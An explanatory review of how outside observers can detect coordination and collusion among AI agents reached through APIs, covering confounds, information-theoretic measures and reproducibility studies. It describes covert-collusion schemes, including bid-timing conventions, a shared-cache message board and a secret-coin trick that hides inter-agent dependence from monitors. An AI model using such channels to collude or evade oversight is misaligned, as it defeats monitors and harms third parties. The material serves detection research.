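# What outside observers can infer about coordination between AI agents reached only through APIs

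## What an outside observer of API agents can see

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. The program sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out the action it names (such as a web search or a bid in an auction) and sends back the result so that the model can choose the next step. Many of the strongest models run only on servers that their developers control, and everyone else reaches them through an application programming interface, or API, which takes a prompt and returns a reply. People now run many such agents alongside each other, and the agents sometimes act together. Someone outside the company that serves the model may see two agents behave alike and still be unable to tell whether they communicated, because shared software, shared instructions or chance can leave the same record as communication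 would.

Agents can affect each other through messages, markets or a shared environment. In the game behind *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), each agent is invited in its prompt to write to its teammates and to keep up to 1,000 characters of private notes that the teammates never see. In a market, one agent's bid changes the conditions another faces. To study a shared environment, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents one small store for saved values and presented it to each as its own scratch space. They found that agents running on some models picked up and used what the others had left there. In July 2026, outside a controlled study, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments used a shared software cache as a message board.

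Agents *coordinate* when their actions depend on one another, through messages or through reasoning about each other, in a way that serves a joint result. *Collusion* is coordination that the agents were not supposed to engage in and that harms a third party or defeats a rule. The agents with the shared store coordinated without colluding, since they only finished their arithmetic. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of collusion in which competing firms send agents to bid on a procurement platform, and some of the agents agree among themselves who wins each round and at what price. A convention about the phrasing or timing of bids can carry the few bits they need to do this, so they need no explicit message and the platform's operator sees only well-formed bids.

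### What comes back from a call

The request shown in Anthropic's *working with messages* contains a model name, a limit on the reply's length and a list of messages. The reply contains an identifier, the text, the model's name, the reason the text stopped, and counts of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The interface is stateless, so the caller sends the whole conversation again with each request. The caller may also insert earlier "assistant" turns that Claude, Anthropic's model, never wrote, so a transcript alone does not prove which model produced which line.

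OpenAI's example reply adds a creation time, the developer's instructions and an error field that can hold a notice about misalignment. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which record how likely the model made each token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to twenty candidate tokens, while Anthropic returned none. Callers can also keep their own records, most importantly of how long each reply took and which tool calls their programs carried out.

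The provider does not expose the model's weights (the numbers that define the model), its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each reply), the serving software, or any instructions the provider adds. It also withholds much or all of the model's reasoning, though OpenAI can return reasoning in encrypted form for use in later turns.

How much of this is hidden depends on the observer's access. A *caller* runs the agents through an API and so knows what the agents' program sends. A *bystander* sees only what the agents do in public. An *admitted investigator* has access to the provider's records, and is an outsider only because they don't work for the provider.

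| | Caller | Bystander | Admitted investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and saved notes | Everything the caller's program sends | None | Whatever the provider logged |
| Replies | Full visible text | The part that agents publish | Logged text |
| Tool calls | Yes | Only their public effects | Logged calls |
| Timing | Delay of each reply | Public timestamps | Server times |
| Token counts | Yes | No | Yes |
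| Model reasoning | Little or none | None | Only if logged and shared |
| Version served | The name in the reply | A guess | Deployment records |
| Weights and activations | No | No | Only by separate agreement |

These positions depend on which agent is being observed. A firm that runs one bidding agent is a caller towards that agent and a bystander towards all the others. The monitor in Ghanem's set-up is a bystander with a fairly good view. It sees messages, tool calls and timing, though perhaps for only some of the agents, and it has no access to the weights, activations or private prompts of other organisations' agents.

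### A model of one reply

A single equation covers all of these cases:

Y = f(X, V, H, U)

Y is the reply, X is the visible prompt, and V is the version of the model and serving software that handled the call. H is the *hidden state*, meaning anything that shapes the reply but isn't returned to the observer, such as private reasoning, a system prompt or a stored conversation. U is a random draw that covers the random choice of tokens and small numerical differences in serving. The observer sees X and Y. A bystander can't see most of X, and the agent's private notes are part of H.

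By sending the same prompt many times, a caller can estimate how often each reply occurs. That estimate is an average over every version and hidden state that happened to be in service during the test. Cai and colleagues write out a simple case, in which a provider routes a request to the advertised model with probability p and to a cheaper substitute otherwise:

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

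The caller receives draws from the left-hand side and never sees the two terms on the right separately. A provider may also change p, or the model itself, without changing the model's name.

With two agents, there are two such equations. The agents are in contact if something the first one did has entered the second one's prompt or hidden state. But their replies can also be correlated without contact if the two equations share the same V, the same hidden instruction in H, or the same piece of news in X.

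### Dependence and where it comes from

Two agents' replies are statistically dependent if learning one of them changes the odds on the other. Mutual information measures by how much, on average:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of replies and compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the agents were independent. The sum is zero exactly when they are independent. If two agents each choose left or right with equal probability and always agree, the sum is one bit, because seeing one agent's choice reveals the other's.

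An observer cannot tell from dependence alone what produced it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for explaining dependence in a posthumous 1956 book. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or they have a *common cause*, an earlier event that accounts for the link. Once one knows whether the common cause occurred, the dependence disappears. For agents, a common cause is something they share, such as weights, a prompt or an event, that makes their behaviour similar without any contact between them.

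Reichenbach illustrated his common cause principle with a touring theatre company whose two leads tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version given in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. When both are ill, there is still about a 12 per cent chance that the food was fine. The principle supports a conclusion about the pattern over many nights but does not settle the cause of any one coincidence, which matters when the evidence about a group of agents is a single striking episode.

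A provider's update can make agents' choices correlate even if the agents never communicate. For example, a provider might serve one version of a model on half of all days and another version on the rest, under the same name. When asked to choose left or right, the first version picks left 90 per cent of the time and the second picks it 10 per cent of the time. Two agents that use this model on the same day, without communicating, will both pick left on 41 per cent of days, compared with 25 per cent if their choices were independent. Their choices share about 0.32 bits of mutual information across all days, but none among days when the same version was served.

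Sorting by version removes only that one cause. According to the encyclopedia entry, two effects with two common causes stay correlated after an observer controls for only the first. Two agents running the same version may still behave alike because they share a hidden instruction or received the same news item. Statistical dependence between the agents is evidence of contact only once the observer has held all these other causes fixed.

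Slow drift can also make unrelated quantities look connected. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate across years, although neither affects the other and they have no obvious common cause. Successive measurements of a rising quantity are not independent. Likewise, a thousand messages from two long-running agents may amount to very few independent observations, so repeated fresh runs provide better evidence.

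Shared weights are the hardest source of similar behaviour to rule out, because they can produce coordination as well as imitate it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) used models from seven developers through a single API service. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues' summary, agents on frontier models coordinate well with copies of their own model and poorly across models. Each copy may be reasoning correctly about a partner like itself, which would be coordination without any communication channel. But the copies may instead just share habits, and would give the same answers with no partner in mind. The game scores fit both explanations, though changing what the agents are told about their partner could help distinguish them.

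Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same visible data, so more data of the same kind cannot favour either one. In a standard example from causal modelling, X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes once Y is known. X may act on Z through Y, Z may act on X through Y, or Y may act on both. If X and Z are the actions of two agents and Y is the contents of a file they share, the first agent may have written the file for the second to use, the second may have written it for the first, or an outsider may have written it for both. An observer who knows only how often the contents and the actions occur together cannot tell which of these happened, but could with timestamps or a record of authorship.

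More generally, mathematicians have shown that any correlation can be given a common cause if one is free to postulate hidden variables, and according to the encyclopedia entry, Reichenbach's principle in its bare form is not falsifiable. API agents have plenty of hidden state that could be used to explain away a correlation between them. Passive observation alone cannot rule out such an explanation, so a stronger case needs an intervention or some independent limit on what the hidden state could contain.

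Abrahamsson and colleagues gave two of their four agents halves of one calculation. In one run, for instance, one agent had to find the sum of the digits of 861298, the other the sum of the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product. The program drew the numbers at random for each run, so neither shared weights nor a standing instruction could supply the missing half. The experimenters then made the agents' shared store private to each agent and left the rest of the interface unchanged. Runs in which both agents answered correctly fell from 49 of 50 to none in one implementation, and from 47 of 50 to none in a second, built separately by another researcher. This is about as clear a demonstration of a channel as a caller can get without the provider's help, but it required control of the store, which a bystander would not have.

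*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, by La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, argues that much of the literature on "emergent" behaviour among language-model agents lacks tests of this sort. Researchers in these studies let a system run and report what looked interesting, which makes it hard to tell coordination from coincidental outputs or from what a capable model would have done anyway.

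### When no dependence shows

It is no safer to infer that agents are unconnected because their behaviour shows no dependence. Under the usual rules of causal modelling, a causal structure implies that certain variables are independent, but never that connected variables are dependent. The inference therefore also requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that influences do not happen to cancel out. This is a strong assumption to make about agents that may be hiding something.

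Two agents can cancel influences on purpose if they share a secret fair coin toss, fresh each round. The first agent publicly posts a random 0 or 1. The second posts the same digit if the coin fell heads and the opposite digit if it fell tails. The second post is determined by the first post and the coin, but to anyone who can't see the coin the two posts are independent, with zero mutual information. Real agents would seldom cancel influences this exactly, but they may not need to. Ghanem argues from information theory that below some rate of covert communication no black-box detector does better than guessing, but he has not yet measured that rate for actual agents.

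Agents can also leave an open channel unused because nothing in their prompt leads them to check it. In the store experiment, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6-astra shared a store in every run. They read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 when it didn't. An observer who saw only the runs without the clause would have had little sign that the agents could exchange anything.

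### Four questions

People who ask whether agents are coordinating often mean several things at once, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

With enough independent runs, an outside observer can tell from replies or public actions whether the agents' behaviour is statistically dependent. Coordination in the full sense also requires that the dependence serve a joint result.

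*Is there a channel?* A channel is a path by which one agent's action can reach another. Finding one usually requires control of the environment or a log of it, and does not show that the channel made any difference. Abrahamsson and colleagues count a run as coordinated whenever an agent reads a value that another agent wrote, which is a looser definition than the one above. In one such run, two agents with unrelated sums both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One of them read back 77, the other's answer, but noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer of 52, so the shared value did not change the result.

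*Is there intent?* In the same run, an agent with half of the joint calculation wrote that the other half "has not been supplied, so I will save the known intermediate result". The saved value later helped the agent's partner. The more natural reading is that the agent meant it as a note to itself, because the prompt described the store as a place for intermediate work. None of the study's counts measure whether an agent wrote an entry for another agent.

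It matters which model is acting, because models behave very differently. With the store available, gpt-6-astra's agents read one another's entries in every run, while those of Google's gemini-3.7-flash did so in none of 100. A caller can identify the model only by the name returned with each reply, which is the provider's own statement about what it served. In the first phase of the replication, 56 of 5,466 calls returned neither a model name nor a provider, and the software had to repeat them.

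## Measuring coordination from choices alone in a guessing game

The agents in the shared-store experiment coordinated through values that one agent saved and another read. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups without a shared store. His agents exchanged no messages, could not see each other's guesses and did not know how many others were playing, so any sign of coordination had to come from the numbers they chose.

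Goldstone and colleagues devised the game for experiments with people. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, each agent learns only that the sum was "too high" or "too low", and the group tries again. On the project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If they all guess 5, the sum is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, so a group of identical agents alternates between the two and never wins. The group would win if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number.

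The main experiments used groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14). The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was 1. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. All three list the agent's earlier guesses and the feedback after each. They also tell the agent to start with binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range still open, and to anchor its guess on the group feedback. The *Plain* prompt adds nothing more. The *Persona* prompt opens with a paragraph about a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The *theory-of-mind* prompt keeps the persona and also tells the agent, as a secondary approach, to think through what others might guess, consider whether they are guessing higher or lower, and adjust its own guess to complement the group.

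To choose the group size, he first ran 7,150 games with a shorter prompt, 50 for each combination of 13 group sizes (3 to 15) and 11 temperatures (0 to 1). Each additional member lowered the odds of winning by about 8 per cent, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50 per cent. The temperature result suggests that a group could win without its members reasoning about each other, because randomness makes otherwise identical agents guess differently and some combinations of guesses will happen to add up to the target.

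### Information that only a pair carries

Riedl looks for coordination in the form of *synergy*, which is information that several sources carry together and none carries alone. The standard example is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. Let A and B be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let C be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who learns only A still gives C even odds, and the same goes for B. Someone who learns both knows C for certain:

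I(A;C) = 0, I(B;C) = 0, I(A,B;C) = 1 bit

That whole bit is synergy. If A, B and C were instead three copies of one coin flip, A and B would each reveal C, and the bit would be *redundant*. The secret coin described earlier, which let two agents hide the link between their posts, also relies on XOR. The first post and the coin together determine the second post, but neither does so alone.

Most real cases mix the two. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

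I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is the information that both sources carry, Un₁ and Un₂ are the information that only X₁ or only X₂ carries, and Syn is the information available only from the two together. The data also give the information in each source alone, which equals Red + Un₁ for X₁ and Red + Un₂ for X₂. With the equation for the total, that makes three equations for four unknowns, so an analyst must add a rule for measuring one of the parts, usually redundancy. A common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values.

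The amount of synergy measured depends on the rule used to calculate it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) work through a function that returns 1 only if two fair coin flips both come up 1. Together, the flips carry 0.81 bits about the result. Riedl and Rosas measure synergy directly, as how much one could disclose about the result without revealing either flip, and get 0.31 bits. The smaller-value rule gives 0.5 bits for the same function. Both figures are positive, so synergy is present under either rule, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

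### Three scores for a group

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess, so a positive result means the agent contributed more than its share. These deviations sum to the group error V, the amount by which the group missed the target. He then splits the values in each series into a high half and a low half, and compares each round with the next.

The *pairwise synergy* score takes the current states of two agents and decomposes what they reveal about the pair's joint state one round later:

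I(Xᵢ,ₜ , Xⱼ,ₜ ; (Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ , Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁)) = Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Red + Syn

He computes Syn for all 45 pairs in a group of ten and takes the median. He calls this "emergence capacity".

The *group-error score*, his "practical criterion", compares how well the group error predicts its own next value with how well the agents predict it one at a time:

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive score means that the total predicts more than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. The subtraction counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it, so a negative score does not rule out synergy. If ten agents all switched between high and low in perfect step, the group error would carry one bit about its next value and so would each agent, for a score of 1 − 10 = −9.

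The *triplet gain* measures whether three agents together predict the next group error better than the best two of them:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ , Xⱼ,ₜ , Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − (the largest value for any two of the three)

The median covers all 120 triplets. Riedl also uses I₃ alone to measure how closely the agents' behaviour aligns with the group's goal. In theory, G₃ can never be negative, because adding a third agent cannot reduce the information, so a positive raw value is not evidence of coordination.

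Short games distort all three scores, because estimates of information from a small sample tend to be too high. This bias raises the pairwise and triplet scores but tends to lower the group-error score, which subtracts ten inflated estimates, one for each agent, from a single inflated one. A 15-round game has 14 transitions between rounds, which the triplet calculation divides among 16 cells, one for each combination of three agents' states and the next group error. With so few observations per cell, chance patterns look like information. By a standard approximation, three agents with no connection to the group's next error would still appear to carry about 0.36 bits of information about it. Riedl reduces the bias by analysing only pairs and triplets, using only two levels, and adding half a count to every cell before estimating probabilities. As a check, he repeats the analysis with a different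 bias correction and, separately, with three levels. The main safeguard is a null model, a shuffled version of the same data that should contain the same bias.

### What each shuffle removes

The data from one game form a grid with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Shuffling within rows randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. This preserves each round's total, and therefore its feedback, but breaks up any agent's consistent habits. If a score drops after the shuffle, it depended on which agent made which guess, so the shuffle tests whether the agents are interchangeable. It cannot distinguish roles that agents adopt in response to each other from fixed habits, such as a persona that always guesses low.

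Riedl describes the shuffle across time in two ways. In the main text, he shifts the agents' sequences relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own rhythm but breaks the alignment between agents. A score above this null cannot come from individual rhythms alone. In the appendix, he cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks in the same way for all agents, which keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks the order of the rounds. A score above the block-shuffle null shows that order matters. This is a weaker finding, because order would also matter in a group whose members only reacted to the last feedback.

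The main results rely on the block shuffle. To guard against the weaker reading, he first removes each agent's linear trend over time. In a separate check, he subtracts the behaviour of a naive agent that follows binary search mechanically.

### Results by prompt and by model

Success rates on GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Pairwise synergy exceeded the shuffled null in 37 per cent of Plain groups, 44 per cent of Persona groups and 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups. The group-error score exceeded the null in only about 3.5 per cent of all games at the 5 per cent threshold, fewer than chance alone should produce. Riedl relies on pooled tests for this score. After he subtracted the median of the null, the typical score was above zero under every prompt (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Plain, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for Persona and 0.02 for theory of mind).

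The evidence on both scores is weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl's project page describes both scores as "significantly elevated" under that prompt, but the paper's figures do not support this.

The theory-of-mind prompt did change I₃. Triplets of agents predicted the next group error better than the null under this prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not under the other two. The triplet gain stayed near zero, so the best pair predicted about as well as all three agents. A separate statistical model, which does not require sorting the data into high and low, found lasting differences between agents in more groups under Persona than under Plain, and in the most groups under theory of mind.

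These findings depend on analytical choices. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed linear trends, pairwise synergy was significant for Plain and Persona but not for theory of mind (p = 0.991). When he subtracted the mechanical binary-search agent instead, it was significant only for theory of mind (p = 0.025). He considers the second correction stricter and attributes the earlier null result for theory of mind to sparse data. He may be right, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many analyses is weak evidence for a result that disappears under the other correction.

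The link to performance is also weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's estimate of how much the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance through synergy just missed significance (p = 0.053). Coordination in the full sense has to serve a joint result, so a change in the pattern of guesses without a change in the success rate is limited evidence of it.

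He repeated the experiment with four other models. The p-values below pool all groups for each model.

| Model | Groups that won: Plain / Persona / theory of mind | Pairwise synergy | Group-error score | I₃ | Triplet gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | <0.001 | 1.000 | <0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | <0.001 | 0.015 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | <0.001 | 0.662 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
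| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 1.000 | <0.001 |

The I₃ column is hard to reconcile with interpreting I₃ as alignment on the goal. Llama 8B has a significant value although its groups nearly always lost, and Qwen3 does not although its groups won more than half their games. Most Llama 8B groups got stuck swinging between too high and too low, which makes their error very predictable. I₃ may therefore be measuring predictability, whether or not it helps the group.

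Qwen3 also needed a different prompt. Its agents reasoned endlessly when the feedback seemed contradictory, such as when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. That instruction by itself encourages stable habits, and Qwen3 had the highest rate of lasting differences between agents under the theory-of-mind prompt, at 97 per cent of groups.

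### Dependence through the feedback

The agents send no messages, but they can still influence each other through the feedback. Each agent's guess is added to the sum, the sum determines the feedback, and every agent's next prompt includes that feedback. When the sum is close to the target, one agent's guess can change what all the others read. The feedback is therefore both a common cause of the agents' next guesses and a channel between them that carries at most one bit per round.

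Three agents that never consider each other can still score above zero on all three measures. Suppose each picks high or low by a fair coin flip in the first round, the feedback reports the majority choice, and all three choose the opposite in the second round. Over many such games, the first group error determines the second, so it carries one bit of information about it. Each agent's first choice matches the majority three times in four and carries only 0.19 bits. The group-error score is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.19, or about 0.43 bits. Any two agents' first choices together carry 0.5 bits and all three carry one bit, so the triplet gain is 0.5 bits. Pairwise synergy is 0.31 bits.

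All three scores are positive, although each agent only followed a public signal. In a longer game of this kind, reordering the rounds would break up the agents' reactions to feedback, so a test against reordered rounds would count those reactions as structure beyond the null. Shuffling guesses among the agents would change nothing, which would correctly indicate that they had no roles.

Riedl addresses this problem by subtracting the part of each reaction that a mechanical binary-search agent predicts. But real agents at temperature 1 react with random variation, and some react more strongly than others, so part of the response to feedback probably remains. Riedl himself explains the theory-of-mind result by the feedback, writing that since agents cannot observe one another, they "couple to the aggregate signal".

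An experimenter could break the feedback loop by replaying to all ten agents the feedback recorded in another game. The agents would still share an input, but their guesses could no longer influence each other. Any remaining dependence between the guesses would come from shared input, weights or instructions, and any additional dependence in the live game would come from the feedback loop. An experimenter can run this test through an API, but only if they control the agents' program.

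Researchers can make a similar comparison when agents do exchange messages. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly assign probabilities to five categories of gender stereotyping. In some runs, a message at regular intervals told each agent its own previous distribution and the average of the others'. Liu measured how far each agent's answer moved from its previous position, then divided that by the movement in a baseline of isolated agents. The previous position already included any blending with the others. The ratio was 0.80 with the messages, 0.98 without them, and 1.08 when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the peers' average. The reduction in movement also disappeared in rounds without the message.

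That is good evidence that the content of the message matters. But the message also reminded each agent of its own earlier answer, which could make it more consistent even without influence from its peers. Liu did not run a control with the reminder alone, so he treats the reduction as an upper limit on social influence.

### From the prompt to the mechanism

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so he can attribute differences between the conditions to the prompts, which he could not have done by observing existing agents. The theory-of-mind prompt made triplets of agents more informative about the group's next error. The guesses alone don't show how it did so, because at least two mechanisms could produce the same guesses.

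Agents may work out what others are likely to guess and choose a number that fills the gap. Some of their written answers read that way. One agent wrote that if anyone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

Alternatively, the instruction may simply push agents away from the midpoint, in directions that depend on persona and chance. Each prompt repeats the agent's past guesses, so an early difference tends to persist and look like a role. This can happen without any agent having an accurate picture of its partners. The agents' written explanations do not establish which account is correct, because a model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its choice.

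To help separate these accounts, a fourth prompt could tell agents to stay a little above or below the midpoint, with no mention of other players. If the guesses showed the same pattern, reasoning about others would not be needed to explain it. The design also has no group that receives the theory-of-mind instruction without a persona, so it cannot show whether the instruction works on its own.

Riedl ran the Llama models on his own hardware, so a researcher could look inside them for a representation of the other agents' guesses. But his analysis uses only the numbers the agents chose and the text they wrote. He cautions against reading higher-order synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since simple learning rules and models of contagion can also generate it.

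### The case for a formal criterion

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should stop using "emergence" and "synergy" as loose praise for systems that perform well. They propose instead that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The advantage is that others can dispute such a claim, because a researcher has to name the parts, target, time scale, redundancy rule and null model, and a critic can change any of them and rerun the analysis. Much of the criticism above is possible because Riedl's paper states these choices.

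Riedl and Rosas also caution that the theory does not determine which analytical choices to make, and that no redundancy rule is best for every purpose, since some of the properties researchers want from such rules contradict each other. Before claiming synergy, researchers should rule out shared experimental cues, dependence between successive rounds, and small-sample bias as explanations. Riedl and Rosas add that complex behaviour does not imply an equally complex mechanism, and that researchers should support claims about mechanism by disabling parts of the system or comparing models of increasing complexity. If the individual agents predict almost nothing, a positive group-error score shows only that the total predicts itself.

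Ten agents are also too many for a complete analysis. The number of terms grows so fast that the full decomposition becomes impractical at about six sources, so the guessing-game study stops at pairs and triplets. It could therefore completely miss coordination among four agents. For example, if the next group error depended on whether an even or odd number of the four had guessed high, the guesses of any three would give no information about it.

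The bigger difficulty in looking for collusion is that synergy covers only one form of coordination. Riedl and Rosas note that identically behaving agents can supply only redundant information. Agents that all quoted one agreed price would show high redundancy and little synergy, but so would copies of one model that had never been in contact.

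## Separating coordination from sampling randomness in repeated agent societies

Riedl could judge whether a group's score was unusual because he ran hundreds of groups. Researchers who simulate societies of agents often run each society only once, so they cannot tell whether a tie between two agents would form again. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran the same society ten times to find out (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 2026).

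The society has fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it writes itself. The agents have no task. They can use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, and the set-up doesn't determine whom they contact. An agent wakes when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. The ten worlds all started from the same conditions, and each ran for about 70 hours.

The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers served it on their own hardware as a *pinned model*, meaning one whose exact weights and serving software are fixed and can be checked. They did not fix the random seeds, and they attribute the differences between worlds to random token sampling and its effect on the timing of agents' turns. Small numerical differences in serving probably contributed too, since the system spread requests over four servers.

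### What recurred and what did not

All ten worlds developed similarly. Agents contacted many others in the first hours, and most pairs then fell silent. Alisch and colleagues call a pair a *sustained dyad* once the two agents have been in contact for seven consecutive hours, counting any hour in which one messages, mentions or reads the other. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained dyads. Of 37 measures of the society, 32 met the study's criterion for stability, which is a standard deviation across worlds below 71 per cent of the mean. This criterion is lenient, but most measures varied far less than it allows. The five that failed concern whether similar agents tend to pair up. Their averages were close to zero, which makes this test very hard to pass.

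Particular pairs recurred much less reliably. The table compares the observed counts with two baselines. In the first, every pair is equally likely to last. The second is a null model that keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each world but randomises who those partners are.

| Sustained in at least | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are alike | Expected from sociability alone |
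|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.29 | 2.2 |

Of the 544 pairs, 370 lasted in only one world. Twenty-three lasted in four or more, nearly twice as many as sociable agents would produce by chance (p < 0.0025), but these 23 pairs account for only about one in eight of the sustained dyads in the ten worlds.

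The worlds had no contact with each other, so if a pair recurs more often than expected by chance, the cause must be something the worlds share, such as the two personas or the model's weights. Recurrence does not show whether the agents coordinated within a given world. A count of recurring pairs would also not include two agents that colluded once, after a chance exchange.

The recurrence of pairs did not replicate on another model, Llama 4 Scout. In ten Scout worlds, no pair lasted in four or more, although the null model predicted 1.9 such pairs. A single run can also mislead. In the Qwen worlds, pairs became sustained dyads 1.29 times as often as average if their first messages were alike in emotional tone and stood out from other agents' messages. The first Scout world gave a similar figure of 1.39, but the average over all ten was 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

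### Why the study left out GPT models

Alisch and colleagues ran no GPT-series models. They ran one world on Gemini 3.8 Flash through its API and made no claim about whether its results would repeat. Their main reason is that providers may update API models without notice. If ten worlds run over several days turned out differently, the cause could be an update rather than chance.

The researchers also wanted to score the agents' private reasoning for emotions and personality traits, which closed APIs either withhold or summarize. They used *activation probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal numerical states. They passed the agents' text through two other open models and probed those instead of the agents' own model, so an outside observer could do the same with any visible message. The finding about first messages is based only on visible messages.

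Lastly, a third-party API gives no way to audit the settings that control how the software picks tokens.

A study cannot attribute all variation between runs to chance if the model may have been updated between them. Updates matter less in an experiment that randomly assigns runs to two conditions, because an update would affect both conditions alike.

### Randomness that remains at temperature zero

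A language model gives every candidate token a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard rule:

P(i,T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1, the split becomes about 66 to 34 at 0.6, the temperature used in the ten worlds. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

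Hosted services often return different replies to the same prompt even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because the scores vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

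Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies varying server load as the main cause of nondeterminism, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. An unrelated customer's traffic can therefore change an agent's reply. The paper also showed that a common explanation, parallel calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), was incomplete, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time.

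The effect is easy to observe. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. To fix this, the lab rewrote the affected operations so that their results no longer depend on batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes adding the rewritten operations to SGLang, a program for serving models.

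Numerical noise also affects replies at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it across several GPUs and batch sizes and found that it barely changes probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice is already uncertain.

### Exact replay and hosted APIs

*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable inference, reports 10,000 runs that all matched bit for bit on two machines with the same type of GPU, identical software and a fixed seed. But moving to a different type of GPU changed the scores by about 0.0000001.

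Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched between a provider and a verifier who knew the model, settings and seed. The verifier predicted each token from the provider's preceding text, so a mismatch at one position did not carry over to the next. If the verifier wrote its own reply instead, the first mismatch could change the text that followed. If each token independently had a 98 per cent chance of matching, a 300-token reply would match in full in only about 0.2 per cent of attempts.

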